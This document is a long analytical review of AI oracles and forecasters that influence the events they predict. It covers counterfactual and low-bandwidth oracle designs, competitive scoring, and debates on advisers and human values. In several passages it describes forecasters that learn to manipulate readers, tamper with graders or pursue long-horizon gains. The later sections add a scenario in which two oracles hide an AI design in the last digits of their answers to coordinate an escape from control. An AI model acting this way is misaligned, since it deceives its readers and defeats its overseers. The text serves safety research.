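Researchers in machine learning don't always prefer stable models, either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where methods for finding stable points end up at the worst possible "performative risk", the average loss after people have reacted. The theatre would be such a case if its chance of success were 10% plus 0.8 times the forecast. Retraining would lead to a forecast of 50%, which is the only forecast that matches the resulting chance but also has the highest expected loss, 0.25. A forecast of 0% or 100% would have an expected loss of only 0.10.

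*Outside the Echo Chamber* therefore studies how to minimise performative risk directly. That may suit a company that wants its model to have a low loss on the customers it ends up with. But using this method on a powerful question-answerer would train it to steer events through its answers, and in this example the training would not favour saving the theatre over ruining it.

### How steering could come back

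A developer who uses only ordinary gradient descent could still end up with a forecaster that steers outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways this could happen, including selection among whole models, search inside a model, and generalisation from historical data.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated the effect of selection in small experiments. In one test, a model predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best honest forecast for both is zero. But if the model forecasts more than 0.5 for one number, the other varies less at the next step and becomes easier to predict. The model can therefore make a worse forecast now to make later ones easier.

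Models trained by ordinary gradient descent made the honest forecasts. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes their settings. The loss function was unchanged, but many learners now made the dishonest forecast. Unlike gradient descent, population-based training responded to the later benefit, because it compared learners after their forecasts had changed the task.

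In a simulated news recommender, population-based training also produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed to benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the small tests but not in the recommender. The experimenters built the opportunities for steering into these toy environments, so we can't infer from the results how often large models would find such opportunities. The results do show that, without changing the loss function, a developer can turn an honest forecaster into one that steers.

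A brief search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 that train a forecaster and test whether it steers outcomes found only surveys and theory. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a model's accuracy on people it has already influenced carries over to everyone else. In the worst case, the forecasts lead people in the sample to behave as predicted but lead the wider population to behave differently. A developer who tested the theatre forecaster only on regular donors might then conclude that it was accurate, even though its forecasts would be wrong for the general public.

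Training only on historical data creates a different problem, because the model never sees a case in which its own forecast affected the outcome. In such cases, reporting the probabilities it has calculated and reporting whatever has the best expected score produce the same forecasts, so training can't distinguish between the two policies. They differ only once people start to read the forecasts. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that if forecasts of 80% and 30% would both be correct, for example, only the score-maximising policy gives a reason to prefer 80%.

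Training may favour the honest policy because it is simpler. Both policies require the model to calculate probabilities, but maximising the score also requires it to work out which report would score best. On historical data, that extra step doesn't improve the score. I find this argument fairly persuasive for a model that never trains on events it has influenced. But if developers keep training the model after release, with a method that reinforces high-scoring forecasts, the extra step starts to improve the score. In the theatre example, it reduces the loss by 0.04 per forecast.

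A model could steer outcomes more easily if it searched over possible answers. It might learn to compare how well different answers would score, because this helps with hard questions. If its picture of the world includes its readers, the comparison could include their reactions. Such a model might also try to make its old forecasts come true. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a policy of being as accurate as possible at the time of the forecast looks the same on historical data as a policy of turning out to be right in the end, because such data offer no chance to influence an outcome after forecasting it.

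How far the steering could reach depends on whether the forecaster is "myopic", meaning that it treats each forecast separately. A forecaster that maximised its total accuracy over all future questions would benefit if people asked many easy ones, and one that minimised its total error would benefit if people stopped asking. Either might give a worse answer now to change what people ask later.

One reader of *Underspecification of Oracle AI* objected that oracles would obviously be myopic by default. A co-author agreed that this was more likely than not, but replied that nothing in training pushes towards myopia and that there is currently no way to guarantee or test for it. Another experiment by Krueger and colleagues supports this caution. They had agents that were set to value only the immediate reward play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against their own past selves. Some learning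 algorithms still produced agents that cooperated with their future selves.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed an oracle that cannot deliberately steer events. It would search its model of the world for a fixed number of steps and give its best guess, without modelling the effects of that answer. It could not try to deceive or manipulate anyone, because that requires predicting how people will respond. Byrnes considers how to build one an open question.

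The proposal also sacrifices some accuracy. Suppose the theatre has a 50% chance of success if nobody publishes a forecast. Byrnes's oracle would forecast 50%, and publishing that number would raise the chance to 55%. This error of 5 points is much smaller than the score-maximiser's 20, but the error would be larger on questions where a forecast changes people's behaviour more.

### Making forecasters compete

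Hudson proposes removing the reward for steering by scoring forecasters against each other. The forecasters make conditional forecasts, predicting what would happen if the reader took each available action. Because each forecast assumes a particular action, it can't change the outcome by changing that action, but a forecaster can still influence which action the reader takes.

Suppose a town is choosing between two builders for a new school. The first has a 50% chance of finishing on time, and the second has a 10% chance. Under the quadratic rule, a truthful forecaster has an expected loss of 0.25 if the town hires the first builder and only 0.09 if it hires the second, because that outcome is easier to predict. A lone forecaster can therefore improve its score by claiming that the first builder has a 5% chance, so that the town hires the second.

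Under the competitive rule, each of two forecasters receives the other's loss minus its own. Hiring a more predictable builder helps both forecasters equally, so the benefit cancels out. The town agrees to act on the more hopeful of the two forecasts for each builder. If one forecaster says 5% for the first builder and the other truthfully says 50%, the town hires that builder, and the dishonest forecaster scores about −0.20. If both say 5%, the town hires the second builder and both score zero, but either could then gain 0.20 by telling the truth.

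In an equilibrium, no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. Hudson proves that in any equilibrium, the reader takes the action they would choose if they knew the true odds, and the forecasters report the truth about that action. Among rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only competitive rules of this kind have this property, so developers are unlikely to get it by accident.

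The proof assumes at least two forecasters who all know the true odds. It also assumes that each forecaster treats the other's report as fixed. Two copies of a model that always give the same answer both score zero whether they lie or not, so training has to hold one copy's answer constant while adjusting the other copy. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants without specifying the meal. A forecast that the professor won't enjoy lunch at one of them could lead the professor to order something cheap there, making the forecast come true.

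Hudson tested the method in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. To make steering appear, he deliberately rewarded models during training for the effect of their forecasts on the reader's choice. Models without competition became very accurate about the actions the reader took. Their forecasts across all actions improved at first but then got much worse, and the reader's results stopped improving at about the same point. With competition, the forecasts and the reader's results both kept improving.

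A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. Making each model compete with an identical copy of itself reduced steering about as well as removing the reward for influencing the reader. Hudson also produced two slightly different forecasts from the same model by randomly switching off parts of the network. Competition between these forecasts reduced steering faster and further. The two forecasts gave different odds, so the method worked here even without the shared knowledge that the proof assumes.

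## A predictor scored only when nobody reads its answer

Byrnes's oracle would leave its readers out of its calculations, but nobody has worked out how to build one. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) try to get much the same forecasts by changing which answers count towards the score. They call their design a "counterfactual oracle" because it predicts what would happen if nobody ever read its answer.

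Their system has a goal, unlike the goal-free systems in Muehlhauser's classification. They assume the worst case, in which the system is arbitrarily intelligent, picks its answers to earn reward, and has at least one available answer that would get people to release it from its confinement, which would bring the highest reward. An ordinary question-answerer in this position would always give that answer. Shutting it down before anyone reads the answer would remove that incentive, but also any incentive to answer well.

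### The procedure

1. Someone asks for a forecast of something that a machine can later measure, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The system answers. Only then does a random device decide, with a small probability such as 1%, to hide the answer.
3. If the device hides the answer, no person ever sees it. A program stores it, waits for the outcome, and scores the answer against a source chosen in advance.
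4. If the device doesn't hide the answer, the operators shut the system down with a score of zero and then read what it wrote. Nobody ever scores that answer.

In the theatre's roof appeal, the forecaster no longer gains by steering the outcome. When it was scored on published forecasts, it did best by announcing certain success. Under this procedure, a forecast counts only if donors never see it, and the appeal then has a 50% chance of success whatever the forecast was. A forecast of 100% then has an expected quadratic loss of 0.50, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. In the other 99% of cases every forecast scores zero, so influencing donors can't offset the higher loss.

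Let F be the quantity in question, o the system's answer and S a strictly proper scoring rule. Let H be 1 if the device hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is H × S(F, o), so the answer with the highest expected reward is the expected value of F given that H = 1. Nobody reads o when H = 1, so changing o can't change that expected value, which restores the condition under which a strictly proper scoring rule rewards honesty.

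The forecast is therefore correct if nobody reads it, but it may be wrong if people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction stayed hidden, the companies made profits of 0 to 25. When it was published, a company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network's error fell to zero only in the hidden cases. For a company that would make 6 if the prediction stayed hidden, the network learned to predict 6, but the company made 7.8 once that prediction was published. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct after publication.

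### The 2012 proposal

The idea appeared before the paper, in March 2012, when a reader of Muehlhauser's post suggested giving a predictor a quantum random number generator. With some small probability, the predictor would output "no predictions today, run me again tomorrow", and all its forecasts would be conditional on that output. The reader got the idea by noticing that a decision procedure can use a predictor without trouble, because the predictor forecasts only what would happen given a particular decision, which breaks the loop between the forecast and the event.

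The random generator matters even if it almost never produces silence. If a predictor without one had to work out what would happen if it said nothing, the most likely explanation for its silence might be a power cut, and its forecast would then describe a day with a power cut. A random draw avoids this problem because the silence it produces is not evidence about anything else in the world.

Other readers soon pointed out that if the predictor is silent today and people ask it the same question tomorrow, its forecast for next month still has to allow for tomorrow's answer. The proposer replied that users would have to limit their questions to things that happen before the next run, such as tomorrow's share prices. In a more drastic variant, the predictor would delete itself with some small probability, and its owners would have to build a new one with a different algorithm if they still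 wanted an answer.

The 2012 comment changes the question and assumes the predictor will answer it honestly. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead change the scoring so that an honest answer gets the highest score, even from a system that would prefer to manipulate its readers.

### Five scored answers in five hundred

The device must hide answers only rarely, or the system is of little use. With a 1% chance of hiding each answer, 500 questions give about five scored answers, with a 12% chance of two or fewer. A 10% chance would give about fifty, but users would lose one answer in ten. Asking many questions at once, which Armstrong and O'Rourke allow, doesn't raise the average. If the 500 questions are asked in five batches of 100, there is a 95% chance that the device hides none of the batches, leaving the system with nothing to train on.

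Developers could instead train the system on historical data first and use the cases where nobody reads the answer only to keep it up to date. When people do read the answer, developers should skip the training step rather than give the system a score of zero. If one answer in 100 goes unread, a learner that treats those zeros as real scores receives 99 uninformative results for every informative one.

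Hidden cases are also too rare to work as a safety filter. If a badly trained system produces one dangerous answer in 500, there is a 99% chance that people will read that answer. The design removes the reward for manipulation, but it does not screen answers before people read them.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argues that in machine learning the design amounts to ordinary supervised learning, except that training never stops and a random draw decides, after the model has answered, which live questions become training examples. Dai takes the case for the draw from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described a similar scheme. Because the model can't tell which questions will become training examples, there can be no noticeable difference between those questions and the others it answers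 in use. A model that behaves well on the scored questions must then behave well on the rest.

Training only on historical data gives no such assurance, because a forecaster trained on past appeals may start to exaggerate once donors read its forecasts. Random hiding leaves some of the exaggerated forecasts unread. Those score badly, and training corrects the model. But Christiano's argument covers only the model's outputs, not what happens after people read them, and the companies' profits still differ from the forecasts.

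The scoring itself may not be secure. Dai first wrote that a system could not cheat a grader that only measures how far its answer is from the outcome, then added a note that he had changed his mind. Alex Turner, another safety researcher, had objected that the grader is a physical machine, so a system that searches for ways to get a good score might tamper with it. As long as the model has no opportunity to tamper, training can't distinguish a model that aims at accuracy from one that aims at a good reading on the grader. Even a model that aims at accuracy might achieve it by changing the outcome. The discussion ended with the conclusion that developers would need "a rather unnatural kind of agent", one that behaves as though it had no influence on the outcome even when it has some.

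Hiding answers also doesn't help if the training method favours models that look ahead, as population-based training did. One participant imagined a method that completely scrambles a model whenever the model fails on a question and otherwise leaves it unchanged. After a long enough run, the surviving model would be one that makes sure it succeeds on all future questions.

### Questions that suit the method

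A program must be able to score the answer without human judgement. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the system is asked whether a medical treatment will work, and its answer is informative only if, whenever the device hides it, somebody tries the treatment and the result reaches the scoring program. The outcome must also arrive soon, because the system needs its score before anyone asks another question that could affect that score. Hiding one answer should also make little difference to events. A question about next week's rainfall meets all these conditions, while one about the result of a close election after a year of published forecasts meets none of them well.

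Within these limits, a question can ask for more than a single number. Suppose a town wants to know which of several firms is most likely to win a contract. The system names a firm and a probability o, and it scores 2o − o² if that firm wins and −o² if it doesn't. If the firm's true chance is p, the expected score is 2po − o². This is highest, at p², when o equals p. Naming a firm with a 50% chance then scores 0.25 on average, and naming one with a 30% chance scores 0.09. The system therefore does best by naming the most likely winner and giving its true chance.

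### When the forecast-free day is not a normal day

A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it can be what a reader needs. Suppose a grid operator buys reserve power whenever a forecast warns of a shortage. On a hot day the chance of a shortage is 40% without the reserve and 2% with it. A counterfactual oracle reports 40%, because nobody buys the reserve if nobody reads the warning. That is far too high as a prediction of what will happen after publication, but it gives the operator a good reason to buy the reserve.

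The forecasts can mislead when more people depend on them. In 2012 one reader expected that governments and businesses would rely on predictors so heavily that every forecast would describe an economy collapsing for lack of them. A forecast can also be too optimistic. Suppose factories learn to close for the day whenever the grid forecast fails to appear. Demand then falls on those days, and the chance of a shortage drops to 5%. The system learns to report 5%, which is correct for days when nobody reads its forecast. When the operator and the factories read that number, the factories stay open, the operator buys no reserve, and the true chance of a shortage is 40%.

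A backup forecast for days when the first is hidden would keep the factories open, but the backup is also a predictor whose answers people read. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this. If a second system answers whenever the device hides the first one's answer, the first has to predict how people will react to the second, which brings back the feedback the design was meant to remove.

The problem can also come back without anyone planning a backup. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that several developers might run counterfactual oracles with separate random draws. When one developer's oracle hides its answer, people are usually still reading the others. Suppose two such systems, each with a 1% chance of hiding its answer, forecast the profit of a company that would make 6 if nobody read a forecast. If the second system predicts 6, the profit in the first one's scored cases is 7.8.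 Once the first predicts 7.8, the profit in the second one's scored cases is about 8.9, and both forecasts keep rising towards the fixed point of 10.5. Even though neither system tries to influence anybody, the same process can lead two systems forecasting a bank's future to the forecast that starts a run.

Using the same random draw for all the developers' systems would solve the problem, because every answer would go unread at once. But rivals, including traders with secret forecasting systems, would have to cooperate. If they draw separately, the answers from two systems both go unread only once in 10,000 questions, and the answers from five all go unread only once in ten billion.

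### Could separate systems coordinate?

Armstrong himself later described a more deliberate failure involving two counterfactual oracles. Each could secretly encode in its answer, perhaps in the last digits of a forecast, the design of an AI that would reward the other. Suppose the device hides the second system's answer, while people read the first system's answer, follow the design and run the AI. The AI then takes control of whatever the second system was forecasting and makes the forecast come true. The first system gains nothing from this, because it isn't scored when people read its answer. It gains when the roles are reversed. If each answer has a 1% chance of being hidden, then whenever one system is scored, there is a 99% chance that people are reading the other's answer, so the exchange would benefit both.

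The systems would not need to communicate, because each could work out that a system built like itself will reason the same way. Building only one oracle doesn't rule this out unless that oracle can be sure that no others exist.

Armstrong first considered a system that takes account only of effects its own answer causes. This wasn't enough, because if its partner commits in advance to sending the dangerous message, the system's best response is to send one as well. He then proposed a decision rule with two stages. The system first assumes it will give a fixed, harmless default answer, and works out what every other system would do in that case. It then holds those responses fixed and picks its own best answer. Offering it a deal is pointless, because it has already assumed it won't take part. The other system therefore answers honestly, and so does this one.

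Armstrong acknowledges weaknesses in the rule. Another system may pretend that it would send its message no matter what. A system that follows the rule also has reason to build a successor that doesn't, and it must know which machine it is and which question it is answering. A critic doubted that developers could guarantee this knowledge for a trained model, since a distant superintelligence could run copies of the model on the same inputs.

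This threat requires systems that choose their answers for reward and reason expertly about each other. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed such systems so that their design would be safe even in the hardest case. A predictor that reports the result of a calculation has no motive to join the exchange, so the threat is mainly a reason not to start with an agent and rely on the scoring to contain it.

### Honest answers that do harm

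Even an honest forecast can be dangerous to act on, or merely to know. A system asked to predict the text of next year's most cited virology paper might accurately describe a method for making a virus more contagious, without aiming to spread that method. Commenters in 2012 similarly worried about arms races, because a reliable answer to "what will we be manufacturing in five years?" would let people start manufacturing it now.

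Dai thinks it is wrong or misleading to call the design both safe and useful. He says a system might predict that a hostile government or AI will take over the source of its scores, and give answers that suit that future owner. He also worries that if the system can only predict human behaviour approximately, its closest approximation might be a human-like agent with values no human has.

### Choosing from a vetted list

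Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a "low-bandwidth oracle" for questions that a counterfactual oracle can't handle. People always read and score its answers, but it can only choose from a list that they have already checked for answers that could lead to its release.

A choice among 1,000 options carries about ten bits of information (2¹⁰ is 1,024), slightly more than two random letters. Ten bits are too few for a persuasive speech or a computer virus, so the limit rules out most of the ways a clever system might use an answer to escape.

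Even a one-bit answer is enough to start a bank run, if the question is whether the bank will fail. Because the system's score depends on what happens after people read its answer, it can also score well by giving an answer that makes itself come true. Suppose it must pick, from a list of 1,000 companies, the one whose shares will rise most this week. The paper's example reward is 1 for naming the company that comes first, 0 for naming the last, and evenly spaced values in between. Without any announcement, a large manufacturer would come first with a rise of 4%, and a tiny mining firm would rise by 1%. But if naming the mining firm leads investors to push its shares up by 11%, that answer also earns the full reward.

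Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the system gives an answer. The question about shares fails this test. They think the worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, because the system then decides the outcome more than it describes it.

Answers that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. In one of their examples, the operators trust messages of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten. They ask one system for the first five bits and another for the last five. This is safe if they can check the first half before asking for the second, but if they can only check the whole answer, each system can supply half of a harmful message. A single system that tried to maximize its total reward over many questions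 could likewise spread a harmful message across its answers. At ten bits per answer, 500 questions would give it about 600 characters, or roughly a hundred words. The system must therefore be myopic, seeking reward only on the current question, and training may not produce such a system.

The method allows questions whose answers are hard to grade. For example, to find out which research project deserves money, the operators can fund the system's choice and a project picked at random, compare the two after a year, and reward the system if its choice did better. The comparison can be entirely subjective, with the operators judging by their own values.

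### A prize for good questions

Users of either design still have to find questions that are both safe and worth asking. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 for suggestions, with $350 for the best question for each design and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. He announced the winners the following June in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020).

Dai and a reader called William_S shared the prize for low-bandwidth questions. Dai proposed predicting crime. William_S suggested drawing up a list of possible criticisms of a plan for building safe AI and asking the system to pick one. People would spend equal time on that criticism and on a random one, then judge which had been more useful.

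Dai won the prize for counterfactual questions outright. In one of his entries, the system predicts the best posts that will appear on a forum for AI safety research. When the device hides the answer, researchers write their posts as usual, and a program scores the prediction by how closely it resembles them. When the answer is shown, researchers can read a prediction of the posts they would otherwise have written later. The system could still exploit flaws in the scoring program, and another AI might have written some of the posts to manipulate the people who read the prediction.

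A reader called cousin_it received $150 for finding a more general flaw. He had suggested asking the system to predict the most useful message that its users would send themselves a week later. But if they also consult the system during that week, their message can include a forecast of the following week's message, which can include another, and so on. Information can then pass back from years ahead, and a hostile AI that appears at any point in those years can write the message that users receive today. Users can break the chain by giving up all week-long forecasts for a week after each hidden answer, and one suggestion in the discussion was insurance to compensate them for the gap. A hostile AI that arises within the single week could still write the message, but only if it were willing to spend effort in a world where nobody read the forecast to influence one where people did.

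Dai's other entry, "Superintelligent Agents", proposes asking the system what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and then doing it. The committee could first have the system forecast the consequences of several actions, then score each forecast and choose the action with the highest score. Although the system would have no incentive to steer its readers, the arrangement as a whole would select actions for their effects on the world.

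## An adviser asked what to do

Dai's committee would score the forecasts itself, using its members' own values. But many people facing a hard decision would rather ask the system what they should do. Muehlhauser argues that either the makers of such an adviser have already solved the problem of Friendly AI, or its advice will probably be unsafe, because "safe" means safe for the things people value.

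The dilemma can arise without hidden goals or self-affecting forecasts, because an adviser with no interest in the outcome could still recommend a plan that ruins something nobody thought to mention. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky had already asked whether an oracle would care enough about the consequences of its answers to warn people who were about to lose something of value. He wondered why an oracle that did care would need human questioners at all, since it would know what they ought to ask.

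### How much advice needs values

In Yudkowsky's example, someone asks an all-purpose adviser for the code of an AI that always does the right thing, and a correct answer would be a Friendly AI. This shows only that answering the hardest question is as hard as building a Friendly AI. A system that can't answer it may still answer easier questions well, just as a doctor can set a broken leg without having settled what makes a life go well.

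Some requests, such as proving a theorem, need no values, because a proof is valid whatever anyone wants. In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue about which outputs of a powerful AI people could trust, Alice first suggests asking which of two policies would better get the world out of the danger from AI. Bob objects that if the designers got the system's goals wrong, even an answer of a few bits could steer the future towards a hostile AI. He thinks her next proposal might work. In it, the system outputs proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance, and a separate checker reports only 0 or 1 before thermite destroys it. Bob's worry is about hostile goals, but Alice's first request also depends on values, because a policy is better only by somebody's standards.

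In other cases, the person asking can supply the values. One commenter in 2012 suggested asking which of three options would best satisfy a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome. Engineers do something similar when they ask software for the cheapest bridge that carries forty tonnes and meets the building code. The code contains requirements that builders have learned matter, often after a collapse, so the software can apply them without any information about why they matter. This works as long as the written requirements cover everything that could go wrong with the designs being considered.

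Another commenter thought advice could be useful even if the adviser slightly misunderstood people. The commenter could give a 12-year-old brother good advice without understanding him perfectly. If their father became vastly more intelligent, they would rather listen warily to his advice than give him complete power over their life. People can reject advice, but this protects them only if they can recognise bad advice.

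### A search through ten thousand plans

In an invented example, a coastal town asks an adviser for the cheapest way to supply fresh water for the next ten years. The town doesn't mention that nearby farms depend on the same groundwater, because everyone there knows that. If the town pumps too much water near the shore, seawater will seep into the ground and turn the farms' wells salty.

The adviser considers 10,000 plans and ranks them by cost. Only 100 of them would ruin the wells, so a plan picked at random has a 1% chance of being harmful. But pumping near the shore is cheap, so ignoring the farms makes it easier for a plan to rank well, and 6 of the top 10 plans would ruin the wells. If the town picks one of those ten at random, the plan has a 60% chance of being harmful. The adviser has reported every cost correctly and has not tried to deceive anyone.

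The danger grows with the number of plans the adviser searches. Suppose 1% of plans are harmful, scores follow a bell curve, and ignoring the farms raises a plan's score by 1.8 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). If the adviser searched 10,000 plans, about six of its top ten would be harmful. If it searched a million, more than nine of the top ten would be harmful on average, though the harmful share of all plans would still be 1%. If people instead drew ten plans at random from the same mixture and took the one with the highest score, it would be harmful only about 6% of the time.

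This happens only if breaking the unstated requirement improves the score. If ruining the wells did not affect the cost, only about 1% of the top-ranked plans would ruin them. The town could also add the farms to its request once somebody thought of them, so the lasting danger comes from requirements nobody thinks to state.

### Whether safety tests would catch the bad plans

A reader of Muehlhauser's post asked for an example of a disaster that a question-answerer without goals could cause. In the discussion that followed, *Can someone help me understand why a non-Friendly Question-Answerer is a bad idea?*, one commenter suggested a cure for cancer that works by killing all cellular life. The commenter admitted that people wouldn't fall for that, but said they might fall for a treatment that alters the mind.

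The reader answered that a therapy like the cancer cure would never pass the safety tests that governments already require. Drugs face stricter tests than toys, and permanent changes to the mind would, one hopes, face stricter tests still. An AI with hostile goals might try to defeat these tests, but a system without goals has no motive to. The reader therefore thought such a system about as likely as a well-meaning but not fully competent human to design something disastrous that passes every test.

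The point about motive is right, and it makes tests much more useful. Suppose the town runs a one-year pumping trial of every plan, and the trial catches nine in ten harmful plans. The table shows the average share of harmful plans in the top ten, with and without the trial.

| Plans searched | Harmful share of the top ten | Harmful share after the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 9% |
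| 100,000 | 86% | 24% |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 46% |

With 10,000 plans, the trial reduces the harmful share from 60% to 9%. A second test that caught 90% of the harmful plans the first one missed would reduce it to about 1%. The two tests might not help against a system that wanted to ruin the wells and knew about both, because it would recommend only harmful plans that pass them.

The comparison with a well-meaning human is weaker because the town's own engineers know about the farms and don't compare a million plans. With a million plans, nearly half of the top ten would be harmful even after the trial.

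A second test may also miss the same harmful plans as the first. The plans that pass the pumping trial may be the ones that take fifteen years to turn the wells salty, and no number of one-year trials would catch those. Repeating a trial also can't reveal other harms that take longer to appear than the trial lasts, or that appear only on a scale no trial reaches. Some plans get no test at all. For example, no agency licenses negotiating strategies, and a country can't try out a peace treaty on a small group first.

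Repeated testing can select for harmful plans that pass the trial, even if the adviser has no motive to defeat it. If the town asks for another plan after every rejection, it will eventually get one that passes, either because the plan is safe or because the trial can't detect its harm. If developers then train the adviser on which plans pass, the training rewards both kinds equally.

These replies apply to harms that are delayed or outside the scope of the tests, and they matter most when people can't reverse a plan after noticing the harm. For a new alloy or a bus timetable, testing and gradual introduction would deal with most mistakes. Muehlhauser's claim that recommended courses of action "will likely be unsafe" is therefore too broad for ordinary advice. It is most plausible for large, slow and irreversible projects, where a superhuman adviser would also be most useful.

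### What language models know about values

The dilemma assumes that it is hard to give a machine human values. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), often explained why with stories about wishes. In one by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the example of the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants in *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods.

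In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that language models should change people's minds about part of this problem. OpenAI's model GPT-4 usually did what users meant instead of what they literally wrote, and it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett distinguished a system that will tell people how good or bad an outcome is when they ask from one that understands human values but might not reveal what it understands. He thought GPT-4 was close to judging outcomes for people about as well as an average person could, which would give them a "human value function" to consult. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

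Barnett argued that MIRI's writers had expected both specifying such a function and making an AI care about it to be hard. He suggested that they had not expected AI to understand ordinary language until just before it reached general intelligence, too late for that understanding to help. In 2010, Yudkowsky had praised the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

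An adviser doesn't need to care about the farms if it reliably tells the town which plans would ruin them. One built on a good language model would probably know that a water plan shouldn't destroy the neighbours' wells, even if nobody had said so. This weakens both halves of the dilemma. Developers can get ordinary good advice without writing a complete formal statement of human values, and an adviser without one may still know a great deal about what people value. However, Barnett's evidence was everyday experience with GPT-4 rather than a controlled comparison with human judges.

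Soares replied that the hard part is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", and was never knowing to call an ambulance when a friend is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. A robust concept would still pick out something good after a very powerful system had searched for whatever satisfied it best. He doubted that even people could name such concepts directly, but thought careful people could point to them indirectly, for example by describing a process of reflection instead of its result. If the process relied on a language model's picture of how people reflect, small flaws in that picture could lead to very different outcomes.

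Barnett answered that GPT-4 understood moral points much subtler than the one about the ambulance. He asked for an example of something people can do in this area that models won't be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares predicted that if upcoming models trained only on text from before 1990 were asked what superintelligent machines should do, they would not come up with the idea of pointing to human values indirectly. He added that this was only a loose test of the relevant ability. Another participant thought Barnett used "human values" to mean what people say when asked, while MIRI used it to mean what they would conclude after much more reflection.

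For an adviser, the dispute depends on the difference between knowing what people value and ranking plans by those values. Suppose the town asks a language model to strike out every water plan that people would object to, and the model catches nine out of ten harmful plans, as the pumping trial did. With 1,000 plans, only 3% of the remaining top ten would be harmful, which nearly solves the problem. With a million plans, 46% would be harmful, because the search finds cheap plans whose harm the model has missed. A model can therefore agree with people about almost every ordinary case and still be unreliable about the plans at the top of a long list.

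Barnett's standard of human-level judgement may be enough for an adviser that compares a few familiar options, but Soares's stricter standard matters for one that searches far more widely than any person could. Quizzing a model on everyday moral dilemmas wouldn't show whether it meets the stricter standard. A better test would give it plans that another system had chosen to win its approval. It also matters who checks the plans, because a model that didn't think of seawater while writing them may well miss it again while checking.

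About a year later, Barnett wrote that he hadn't changed his mind. He restated his point as a claim about current models, which he said usually carry out instructions as users intend and don't pursue a badly worded goal to its literal extreme.

### Asking for forecasts and choosing oneself

A town that doesn't trust the adviser's ranking could ask for conditional forecasts instead, such as what each plan would cost and how salty it would make the wells. The town would then choose by its own values, though whoever writes the questions still decides which consequences to ask about. But a strictly proper scoring rule no longer guarantees honest answers, because the town never finds out what the rejected plans would have done. If it builds a desalination plant instead of relying on the wells, it can check the forecast of the plant's cost but not the forecasts for the wells.

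The same problem arises in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders forecast the results of each action, a decision maker uses the forecasts to choose one, and the market cancels the bets on the others. Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied a decision maker who takes the action with the highest forecast chance of success. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule, one that treats success and failure alike, gives a single expert the right incentives in this case. They constructed an asymmetric rule that does, but proved that in a market with several traders, a trader can always gain by exaggerating.

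*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that must invest in either solar or wind power.

| Investment | Market's forecast chance of a profit | Expert's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

The expert trades last and earns a reward for improving on the market's current forecast, scored by a quadratic rule (here one minus twice the loss, so higher is better). The company then picks the investment that looks more likely to make a profit. If the expert honestly lowers the forecast for solar to 1/3, the company picks wind. The expert had nothing to add to the forecast for wind, so the reward is zero.

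But if the expert also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company picks solar, and correcting the solar forecast earns the expert 2/9 on average. The expert isn't penalized for lying about wind because the company never tries it. The company then has a 33% chance of a profit instead of 40%.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) generalises Othman and Sandholm's result. If the reader always acts on the forecasts, a proper scoring rule must give the same score to any two sets of forecasts that lead to the same choice and differ only on the rejected actions. No proper rule can therefore strictly reward honesty about those actions. The paper also presents rules that reward a forecaster both for leading the reader to the best action and for being honest about that action.

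All these results assume a forecaster that maximises its score. Ordinary supervised training doesn't reward steering, but it can still leave a model wrong about rejected actions. If the model wrongly gives wind a 10% chance of a profit, the company never invests in wind, so no outcome corrects the mistake.

### Choosing at random now and then

Chen and colleagues show that to reward honesty about every action, the decision maker must give every action some chance of being the one taken. Let φ(a) be the chance that the company takes action a, and let S(a) be the expert's expected score for the forecast about a if the company takes it. If the market divides each score by the chance of the action, the expert's expected total is

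Σ φ(a) × S(a)/φ(a) = Σ S(a).

The chances cancel out, so the expert can't gain by influencing the choice and does best by being honest about every action.

Suppose the company takes the more promising investment 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. An honest expert now expects to earn 2/9, or about 0.22, because the correction to the solar forecast counts even though the company rarely picks solar. The false claim about wind would lose 0.32 on average, so a dishonest expert would expect to end up with about −0.10.

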